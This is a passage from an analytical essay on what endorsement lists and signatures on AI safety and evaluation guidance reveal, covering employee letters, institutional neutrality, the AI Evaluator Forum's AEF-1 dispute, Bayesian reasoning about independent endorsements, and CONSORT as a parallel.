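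The distinction between OpenAI's position and its employees' became even less clear when Sam Altman, its chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that helps draft its employees' letter does more than tolerate it, but helping to write a text isn't the same as endorsing it, as the sponsors and delegates behind the sepsis guidelines showed. Google and Meta took no position in their responses, reported in Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although a vice-president at each had signed.

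Employee signatures are a poor measure of company policy. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn, and the blog post gives his results. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed when the company announced its support. They may have agreed with the letter, disagreed with it or been away.

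Some of the signatories weren't speaking for their employers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote in a comment that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Some signatories also had reservations about the idea. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. It also reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

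According to a notice on the site, comments are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. The notice appears above the comments, but readers are more likely to need it above the list of names. They might need it most for Dario Amodei, who is listed as "CEO, Anthropic". A chief executive can sign as a private citizen, but few readers will believe that the company disagrees, and the Business Roundtable's signatories had no title other than chief executive. Anthropic removed the doubt about its position by issuing its own statement.

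The 267 anonymous signatures identify no person whose expertise or reputation readers could consider. An entry such as "Anonymous — Google" gives only the employer's name. People may fear for their jobs, which is a good reason to allow such entries. But of all the signatures on the list, these depend most on the name of an organisation that may not have agreed.

A few days earlier, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a different letter in their companies' names, supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later. Readers could compare the companies' positions directly, but they could not do this with the employees' letter until the companies stated their own positions.

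### Why universities seldom sign

A university finds it particularly hard to reach a collective judgement because it employs people to disagree. In 1967 a University of Chicago committee chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven considered the university's role in political and social action. It called the university "the home and sponsor of critics" and held that the university should not itself be a critic. Its argument resembles Gilbert's account. A university that adopts a position commits its members as a body to that position, and the committee saw no way to do this without inhibiting dissenters' freedom.

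The resulting policy of institutional neutrality is a strong presumption with exceptions. The Kalven committee thought that a university should speak when society threatens its mission or its freedom of inquiry. It also recognised that a university has to make decisions as a property owner and recipient of funds. Many American universities have adopted similar policies since 2023. In 2024, a Harvard working group recommended that the university and its leaders should not issue official statements on public matters that don't directly affect its core function. One of its reasons was that a university risks its credibility when it speaks officially outside its expertise.

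These policies allow some endorsements of consensus guidance. Universities sign DORA because it concerns how they hire and promote their own staff. A university could similarly endorse the Evals-Consensus guidance as good research practice for its own laboratories. But if the accompanying statement also urged governments to rely on the guidance, the university would be taking a position on public policy, and its president would probably decline to sign.

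A university's neutrality policy is meant to leave professors free to sign, and it does. A research centre falls between a professor and a university. Its director can make decisions and its few dozen members know the subject, so it can meet the advertising test far more easily than a university whose historians and surgeons have no view on AI evaluations. This is why such documents usually carry the name of a centre or a professor instead of the university's.

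A centre can cause the same problems on a smaller scale, though. A junior researcher who disagrees with the director may find it harder to dissent from a centre of 20 people than from a university of 20,000. Outsiders may overlook the word "centre" and remember only the famous university in its name. Some neutrality policies therefore cover departments and centres as well. Where they don't, a centre can at least say that it speaks only for itself.

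### What officials and agencies may endorse

Governments restrict endorsements for a different reason, to stop officials from using public office to favour private interests. Under section 2635.702 of title 5 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, federal employees may not use their position or title to endorse a product, service or enterprise. There are narrow exceptions for agencies that have a legal duty to promote something and for official recognition for meeting an agency's standards. Employees also may not use their titles in a way that suggests the government approves of their personal activities.

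Free guidance on AI evaluations may not count as a product, but the organisation that publishes it may count as an enterprise, so a cautious ethics lawyer would probably advise an official not to sign the guidance with her title. She has more freedom as an author, because the same ethics rules let employees give their titles with an article in a scientific or professional journal if a prominent disclaimer states that the views aren't necessarily the government's.

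The restriction applies to employees, and agencies have separate powers. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Under the government's instructions for applying that policy, an agency that participates in such a body doesn't necessarily endorse its decisions. An agency can therefore write a consensus standard into its rules, although its employees may not use their titles to promote the organisation that publishes the standard.

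Agencies can also issue guidance together. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The members wrote it themselves, but they address their advice to third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the companies that develop the models, rather than promising to follow it. For example, evaluators "should" set aside 20–30% of the test items for the final run and should not look at them while they are still adjusting their prompts.

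The document contains no signatures and no commitment by any member. The requirement the members mention, to show that evaluations are valid, comes from the European Union's code of practice. An institute that ignored the advice on test items in its own work would break no promise, and the only penalty would be the embarrassment of not following advice it had just given everyone else.

It is also unclear who agreed to the text. The document describes the network as bringing together countries and the European Union, whereas UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as bringing together their institutes and refers to "agreeing this between institutes". The second description is more plausible for a technical document, because a testing institute can judge how to divide up test items but usually can't commit the ministry above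 it, let alone a whole government.

The network's members made it clearer who was speaking when they addressed their open questions. The Singaporean institute wrote about how to test whole AI systems, the Canadian institute about what evaluators should disclose, and the French institute about priorities when money is short. Each published its answer under its own name, so readers can distinguish one institute's views from what the network agreed on. The French institute also didn't need nine other members to approve its advice.

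### Affiliations in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities names contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, from universities in several countries, and from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. The organisers attached the same notice to this edition, published by Singapore AISI, and to the 2025 edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). According to the notice, contributors express views "in their individual capacities", and these don't necessarily reflect the views of their organisations.

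The way the organisers produced the text supports the notice. In 2025 a planning committee of eight wrote a draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. The committee revised the draft over several rounds to bring out points of broad consensus. The contributors listed are the conference participants, so a name on the list shows that the person attended and had the chance to comment. No step in the process involved asking OpenAI or the University of Oxford for a view, just as Evals-Consensus did not ask the employers of its 121 participants.

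Other passages could give the opposite impression. In the 2026 summary, the writers welcome a high level of expert agreement "across global companies, countries, and institutions". They presumably mean that experts who work in those places agree, but a hurried reader could conclude that the companies and countries do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more careful elsewhere in the same edition, where they describe the International AI Safety Report as "backed by 29 national governments" and claim no such backing for their own text.

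Staff from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority sat on the steering committee, helped to coordinate the writing and provided much of the secretariat. The notice covers their personal views on research, but the authority helped to run the project, so it at least supported the process. The involvement of two contributors from Anthropic is not comparable evidence that the company supported it.

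People with several jobs can also choose which one to list as their affiliation. In July 2026 Dawn Song appeared in the Singapore Consensus under the University of California, Berkeley, and on the "Pacing the Frontier" list as a vice-president at Meta. Both affiliations are correct. Max Tegmark appeared in the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in the 2026 edition under the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation. A reader who judged the breadth of support by counting universities and companies would therefore get a different answer depending on which jobs people listed.

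Leaving affiliations out would be worse. Few readers recognise more than a handful of the names, and an employer is a quick but rough guide to what someone knows. Affiliations also reveal interests. Readers may want to discount a laboratory employee's opinion on how much laboratories should publish, and they can't if the list omits her employer.

The burden falls on the organisation. Its name makes the document look weightier, whether or not anyone with authority has read it. Journalists and ministers tend to leave out the notice that people contributed in their individual capacities, and write that "experts from OpenAI and Google" agree. The organisation could object publicly, but it would then seem to oppose AI safety research, even though it had no quarrel with the document.

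Organisers could avoid this by asking every employer for consent, but employers could then veto what their staff say, and the most critical signatories would be the first to disappear from the list. Scholz could hardly have asked Google for permission to write that Google was making catastrophe more likely. It is more reasonable to let people state truthfully where they work and to require the organisation's consent for anything that implies its approval, such as a logo or an entry under its own name.

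Organisers should then list individuals and organisations separately and print the notice directly above the individuals' names. They could also state who approved each organisation's endorsement. For the laboratory, one sentence would be enough, stating that the chief executive approved the endorsement after the testing and security teams had reviewed all 27 recommendations.

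## What an endorsement list tells outsiders

Suppose the organisers follow that advice and publish a list of 20 organisations, with a note on who approved each endorsement. A small evaluation company reading the list may want to know whether the guidance is good, whether the endorsers follow it, or whether the company's own customers are likely to have heard of it. The list can be strong evidence on one of these questions and almost useless on another.

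### Three kinds of legitimacy

Organisers often collect names to give their guidance legitimacy, meaning that the people affected believe they ought to follow it. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by the basis for that belief. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when an evaluator supports a shared report format because it saves work. Moral legitimacy comes from approval, as when the evaluator thinks that following the guidance is right, or that suitable people made it in a proper way. Guidance has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and hardly consider alternatives.

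A list can provide some legitimacy of the first kind if readers find organisations like their own on it. A small evaluator that sees ten others like it on the list could infer that it has the resources to follow the guidance, but it would learn little about that from seeing ten large AI laboratories. A list can also support moral legitimacy, particularly if it includes both AI companies and their critics, because it then looks less likely that one side controlled the process. But the organisers' account of how they recruited the panel and handled objections is better evidence that neither side did.

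An endorsement list cannot make people take guidance for granted, though years of routine use might. Accountants don't publish the names of firms that endorse double-entry bookkeeping, and organisers who still need signatures presumably still need to persuade people. Even guidance that suits its users' interests, seems proper and is taken for granted can be wrong. Bloodletting for fever met all three conditions among doctors for centuries.

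### Costly signals and cheap talk

In economics, a signal is an act outsiders can see and use to infer something they can't. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when the inference works. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree, and a degree is informative if less able people find it harder to get.

An endorsement can tell outsiders something about the signer if it comes with a promise, such as publishing the documentation of every test. Suppose a place on the list is worth $100,000 in reputation to any laboratory. One laboratory already keeps good records and could honour the promise for $20,000. Another keeps none and would have to spend $300,000. Only the first would gain by signing, so outsiders can infer that a signer probably keeps good records. If the endorsement comes with no promise, signing costs almost nothing and both laboratories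 will sign.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, and can be more so when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. An evaluator that tells other evaluators which report format it will use has no reason to mislead them, because it wants its reports to be comparable with theirs. But a company that hopes to persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary has a reason to appear supportive, whatever it thinks of the guidance.

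Signing can also benefit the signer in ways unrelated to quality. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, announced 97 new members in February 2026, for a total of 146. Jim Zemlin, the executive director of the Linux Foundation, called this "a strong signal" that agents were moving from experiments into real use. But members also get to shape the standards, so a company might join to protect its own products from a rival's preferred standard even if it had no agents in use.

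An endorsement is more informative when the organisation has refused to endorse guidance before. For example, the Infectious Diseases Society of America's support for the 2026 sepsis guideline carries more weight because the society declined to endorse the 2016 edition.

### Letting organisations know what others know

An endorsement list can also help organisations coordinate, whether or not the guidance is good. Suppose ten laboratories want their test reports to be comparable, but each will switch to a shared template only if at least five others do. If the organisers email the template to each laboratory privately, all ten will know about it, but none will know whether the others have read the email, so all ten may wait. If six laboratories publicly list themselves as willing to use the template, each of them can see that five others are ready, and knows that those five can see this too.

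A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies and Super Bowl advertisements work partly by creating common knowledge. The organisers of Evals-Consensus hope for something similar, since the AI Evaluation Digest mentions common knowledge among the things the guidance can give the field.

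The European Commission's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content probably benefits from this effect. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission published a first list of more than 180 organisations that had signed the code. European rules will require machine-readable markings on AI-generated content. A company that makes an image generator has more reason to choose a particular marking if it knows other companies' software will recognise it, and the makers of that software have more reason to support a marking that many image generators use.

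Coordination works even if the endorsers never read the guidance carefully. Twenty laboratories that copy a famous one add hardly any independent judgement, but they will still produce comparable reports. However, a poor template can spread as easily as a good one and is then hard to replace.

### What twenty names are worth

How much an endorsement list reveals about the quality of the guidance depends on how the names got there. Suppose each organisation endorses sound guidance with probability 0.6 and poor guidance with probability 0.3. Each name is then twice as likely to appear if the guidance is sound. A reader who starts with even odds that the guidance is sound can double them for each independent name, so after 20 such names the odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

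"Independent" means that, for guidance of a given quality, one organisation's decision doesn't affect another's. If all 20 follow a single leader, only the leader has judged the guidance, and the odds are just two to one.

Refusals also change the odds. An organisation refuses sound guidance with probability 0.4 and poor guidance with probability 0.7, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the guidance is sound by 4/7. If the organisers asked 50 organisations and 30 refused, the 20 endorsements multiply the odds by about a million and the 30 refusals divide them by about 20 million. The odds are then about nineteen to one against the guidance being sound.

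| What lies behind the 20 names | Calculation | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent judgements and no refusals | 2²⁰ | About 1,000,000 to 1 for |
| Five groups, each following its own leader | 2⁵ | 32 to 1 for |
| One leader and 19 followers | 2 | 2 to 1 for |
| Fifty independent judgements, of which 30 were refusals | 2²⁰ × (4/7)³⁰ | About 19 to 1 against |

The last result follows from how many endorsements the reader should expect. If the organisers ask 50 organisations, about 30 should endorse the guidance if it is sound and about 15 if it is poor, and 20 is closer to 15. The same 20 endorsements would slightly favour the guidance if 24 organisations had refused, and would count slightly against it if 25 had.

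The calculation treats every refusal as a judgement on the guidance. If the 30 organisations never opened the email, their lack of endorsement reveals nothing about the guidance. Readers therefore need to know how many organisations were asked, how many declined and how many never replied, but an endorsement list normally gives none of these numbers.

An endorsement from an organisation that signs almost everything is weak evidence that guidance is sound. If an organisation would endorse sound guidance with probability 0.95 and poor guidance with probability 0.9, its endorsement raises the odds that the guidance is sound by a factor of only 1.06. Twenty such endorsements give odds of about three to one, which is lower than the odds given by two endorsements from the more selective organisations.

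The million-to-one figure also depends heavily on the organisations having decided independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 99% chance that the 20 organisations did so and a 1% chance that they all followed one leader. If every organisation asked has signed, her odds that the guidance is sound should be only about two to one. Even with sound guidance, 20 independent organisations would all agree less than once in 25,000 attempts, whereas 19 followers and their leader would do so 60% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore strong evidence that the organisations did not decide independently. A few published refusals could make a list more convincing, because they suggest that the organisations made up their own minds.

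### How taking part turns into endorsement

The calculation assumes that every organisation on the list decided to endorse something, but readers and writers often treat people who only helped with a document as endorsers. One example is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK initiated the International AI Safety Report, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February and had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel nominated by countries and international organisations gave "technical feedback only" on drafts. According to the disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported its development or those of the chair,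 although he has ultimate responsibility for it.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes the countries' role more generously. It introduces the first edition, from January 2025, as having "the endorsement of 30 nations", but later explains that 30 countries, along with the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN, had nominated the advisory panel. A government that nominates someone to comment on a draft is taking part, but it may do so because it expects to dislike the result and wants to know early.

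*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* similarly describes the second edition as "supported by more than 30 countries and multilateral organisations". The number is right, since 29 countries and three organisations nominated panel members, but "supported" is ambiguous. The report's own disclaimer uses the word for governments' help with its development, while a hurried reader will take it to mean agreement with the findings. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also gets the number of countries right, but its phrase "backed by 29 national governments" has the same ambiguity.

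The number of nominating countries fell from 30 in the first edition to 29 in the second, though anyone who compares the first edition's "30 nations" with the second's "more than 30" may think that support has grown. The United States is not among the 29, and the list of countries doesn't show whether it refused.

Two governments did more than nominate a panel member. The UK's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, the British government owns the copyright, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that he was "delighted to present this Report". India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw also wrote a foreword, as host of the summit where the report was to be presented. He drew attention to the report's material on model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Both ministers welcomed the report, but neither vouched for every finding. For the other 27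 countries, the report records only that they nominated a panel member.

The rules on disagreement don't fill the gap. According to the summary in a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. Contributors should work towards consensus, but the report can note dissenting views if differences persist, as it did for Ireland's representative in the interim edition. It doesn't have to, however, and a panel member who only gives feedback may see no need to dissent from a text that nobody has asked her to accept. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she agrees. Governments in the climate panel, by contrast, formally accept the full reports, so a government that disagrees has an obvious occasion to say so.

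Some disclaimers of authorship are more informative than the one Pouget and colleagues used. A January 2026 paper on auditing AI developers, written by people from more than two dozen organisations, has a similar disclaimer but exempts the corresponding author, Miles Brundage (Brundage 2026). Readers therefore know that at least one person endorses the whole paper.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) explains more fully what each kind of contributor did. Experts from industry could comment on drafts, but the other contributors didn't have to respond, and the industry experts had no vote or veto. An editorial lead resolved disagreements and takes final responsibility. The strategy is explicitly "not a consensus document". A reader who finds an industry expert on the list can infer little more than that this person had a chance to comment.

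### Judging companies by who signed

Outsiders also use lists to judge the endorsers. The Future of Life Institute compares the safety practices of eight AI companies, and one of its indicators is who at each company signed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute organised the statement itself, so it was partly judging the companies by whether their people agreed with its own campaign.

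It found that the signatories included six current staff members of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but nobody from the three companies' leadership. It found no signatories from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only chief executive who signed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI.

The differences between six, five and four are too small to mean anything, especially since the companies differ in size. The numbers look even less useful when compared with the first day's signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter nine months later.

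| Company | Staff who signed the 2025 statement | Staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (Google DeepMind only) | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

The almost ninetyfold rise in Anthropic signatories over nine months probably doesn't reflect an equal rise in worry about AI. The first letter demanded a ban, while the second asked for help in developing tools to slow down if necessary. Colleagues may also have shared the second letter more actively, and people are more willing to sign when hundreds of others at their company have done so. The number of employees on a list therefore depends on the wording and recruitment at least as much as on the company's attitude to safety.

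Zhang's signature is better evidence about z.AI's leadership than six staff signatures are about Anthropic's. However, calling for a ban that applies to everybody doesn't commit z.AI to stopping first. Signing has almost no consequences for the company, except that it would be embarrassing to lobby against such a ban later. A record of whether companies had changed their plans would be harder to compile but much more informative.

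### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company to assess its systems and practices. Besides editorial control and a ban on payment that depends on the findings, the Forum asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. It also asks companies to let evaluators publish freely, with limited and temporary redactions, and not to retaliate against them for unwelcome conclusions.

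Everyone signed in a personal capacity, and the letter gives affiliations only for identification. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also many people who run or work for evaluation organisations. The chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance of Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, all signed. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the organisation founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce now puts the number of signatories at more than 200.

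Evaluators have an interest in companies having to admit them. But some of the conditions would also restrict evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest and turn down certain payments. An evaluator who depended on such payments would lose income by signing sincerely. The letter is therefore more than a request for work, although nobody on the list has committed an employer to anything.

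The signatories refer readers to AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the Forum published in December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering access to models, payments that depend on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

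The letter cites "early adoption" of AEF-1, with links to an evaluation by Transluce, a risk report by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the principles of SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's lead authors, so all three early adopters had staff who helped to write it. Their use of the standard is creditable, but it isn't evidence that outsiders find it useful.

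*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) is better evidence of outside interest because it uses AEF-1 to analyse a range of evaluation projects, though using the standard this way is not the same as endorsing it. It also warns that the standard, which the Forum designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems, fits some of those projects imperfectly.

An endorsement by a regulator would count for more. A note in the reference list of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes AEF-1 as having "key provisions endorsed by the European AI Office", the body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. "Key provisions" could mean two clauses or most of the standard, and "endorsed" could refer to a formal decision or an informal remark at a meeting.

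The Office's public work doesn't establish whether it endorsed AEF-1. In July 2026 it held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, attended by experts from 19 organisations. It presented its own proposal for scoring evaluators, which requires them to be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which announced the workshop report in October, doesn't mention AEF-1 and describes the Office's views as subject to change. The two texts share some aims, but that doesn't amount to an endorsement. Until the Office confirms which provisions it endorsed, if any, nobody should list it as a supporter of AEF-1.

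### The dispute over the Forum's independence

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) asks who funds and staffs the Forum's twelve member organisations. He argues that many belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the research on AI risks. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities create evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three.

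One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, the head of the member organisation Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI projects. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Both signed the September letter. Bak-Coleman accepts that some members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, are exceptions, and that individuals may act in good faith. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who learned of the connections would trust the assessments less. He thinks few people would accept the same arrangement if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

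People involved in the project then contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1. He reports no other response, and this one didn't persuade him. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), goes through the standard's tests for conflicts of interest and lists gaps.

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who has just left or is discussing a job. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months.
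- AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It requires only that the evaluator disclose a competitor's equity stake.
- Evaluators may hope to be invited back, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and donors may hold stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose.

Bak-Coleman's example of the first gap is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. His example of the second is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor that month. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, though Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

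The first objection is a strong criticism of the checklist, since a job offer can influence someone at least as much as a job they left last year. It is a weaker criticism of METR's conduct, because his link leads to the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, where METR had evidently told readers about the talks. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant potential conflicts, which may cover cases its specific questions miss. A specific question would still be better, because an evaluator with a conflict is the person most tempted to consider it irrelevant.

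In such a small field, ties between members are harder to avoid, but they still affect the evidence. Many evaluators learned the work at an AI company or with a grant from one of a few charities. Evaluators don't deny the problem. NPR, which interviewed Stosz and others, described outside evaluators as facing a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

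The ties also matter to anyone who counts the Forum's members as separate endorsers of AEF-1. With the probabilities used earlier, twelve independent endorsements would give odds of 4,096 to 1 that the standard is sound. If shared funders and staff leave only four independent views among the members, the odds are 16 to 1. Bak-Coleman's evidence is a good reason not to use the larger figure, though it doesn't establish that any member follows another.

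### What signers mean

Even independent signers may mean different things by signing the same document. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many readers thought that the signatories wanted exactly this pause and feared that AI would soon destroy humanity.

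Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed some of the letter's early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction, and many didn't expect the laboratories to pause. Some wanted to slow the competition between companies, or to get the public and governments to pay attention. The interviews show that readers couldn't work out the signers' reasons from the letter, but the sample was small and included only early signers, so it can't show how common each motive was among the many thousands who signed later.

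Someone can honestly sign a demand that she expects to fail if she thinks the debate will do good. But a legislator who counted the signatures as support for a six-month pause would have been mistaken about some of them.

Organisers of a Delphi study can reduce this problem by publishing the panel's ratings alongside the list of endorsers. Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues did so in *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (*Nature*, 2022). Their panel of 386 experts from 112 countries and territories agreed on 41 statements and 57 recommendations, and a further 184 organisations endorsed the findings.

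The ratings are much more detailed than the endorsements. They show that the panel was unanimous on some points and that more than 5% of it disagreed with each of six recommendations. An organisation's name on the list doesn't show whether it shared those doubts. The total of 184 endorsements is also hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations had the chance to endorse and didn't. The panel and the endorsers may overlap, as they may for Evals-Consensus. A health ministry that wants to know which recommendations were contested should therefore look at the ratings, and use the list mainly to see who might help carry out the recommendations.

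### How readers respond to dissent and endorsement

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), a survey experiment by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen with American respondents, found that even a modest amount of dissent among scientists reduced support for regulation. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people that experts disagreed tended to have negative effects, whereas giving them a numerical margin of error usually did no harm. Organisers who leave dissenters out of a summary may therefore be right that readers would otherwise trust it less.

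Research on courts suggests the opposite. In *Perceptions of a Polarized Court* (2018), the political scientist Michael Salamone used experiments to study how Americans react when Supreme Court justices disagree. He argues that published dissent may help a ruling win public support because it appeals to democratic values. People who lose a case can see that some judges took their side seriously.

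How dissent affects readers' trust may depend on what they think the disagreement is about. Readers expect judges to disagree over rights, but when scientists disagree over whether a chemical is harmful, readers may reasonably conclude that nobody knows yet. Guidance on AI evaluations covers factual questions, such as whether a pilot run catches faulty tests. It also covers how much a laboratory should publish about a dangerous capability, which also depends on how one weighs openness against safety. Dissent over publication may therefore damage readers' trust less than dissent over pilots, particularly if the organisers print the dissenters' reasons.

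An endorsement can also damage the endorser. In an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang showed some participants *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for US president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), he reports that supporters of Donald Trump who saw it trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. The endorsement had little effect on what people thought of the candidates. Endorsing technical guidance would probably cause a smaller reaction, because a report template is far less divisive than a presidential candidate. But a laboratory's logo may put off readers who distrust AI companies, even if it reassures the laboratory's customers.

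## Whether endorsers follow the guidance

A laboratory's customers may not care what it thinks of the Evals-Consensus guidance, as long as it tests its models well. They want to know whether laboratories that sign run better evaluations than those that don't. The organisers face the harder question of whether signing changes how laboratories run their evaluations. If careful laboratories sign, careless ones don't, and neither group changes what it does, the list helps customers choose but doesn't improve any evaluations.

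### Why signing may change nothing

Because of selection, the organisations that sign already differ from those that don't. In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 40 publish full documentation of their tests. Thirty of these 40 sign, as do ten of the other 60, and no laboratory changes its practices. Full documentation is then published by 75% of the signers and 17% of the non-signers, even though signing had no effect.

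Selection can also work in the opposite direction. An organisation with a bad record has the most to gain from looking respectable, and may sign for that reason if nobody can keep it out. Economists call this adverse selection. It can make signers look worse than non-signers even if signing improved their conduct a little.

An organisation may also free ride by signing the guidance and leaving the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Firms also share the benefits when it succeeds. If most laboratories test carefully, the public may come to trust AI evaluations in general, and a laboratory that signed but tested carelessly would benefit from that trust too.

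A third possibility is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. Organisations adopt the formal rules that outsiders expect of them, but keep those rules apart from daily work, where they would get in the way. A laboratory could write the Evals-Consensus practices into a policy manual that its testing staff never open. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since the manager who signed the endorsement may believe that the staff use the manual.

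### Medical journals that endorse CONSORT

The closest well-studied parallel is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist and flow diagram for reporting randomised trials in medicine. A group of researchers, statisticians and journal editors first published it in 1996. Like much of the Evals-Consensus guidance, it sets out what to disclose about a test. The main difference is that journals endorse CONSORT, but the researchers who submit papers to them have to comply with it.

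In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarise a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and used 27 measures of how completely researchers had reported the trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in other journals on 25 of the 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant at a strict 1% level on five.

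The largest significant difference in an individual item concerned allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). In absolute terms, Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) report in *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* that 45% of trials in endorsing journals described it fully, against 22% elsewhere. More than half of the trials in endorsing journals therefore still left out something essential. On some items, such as the description of the treatments themselves, the two groups of journals did equally well.

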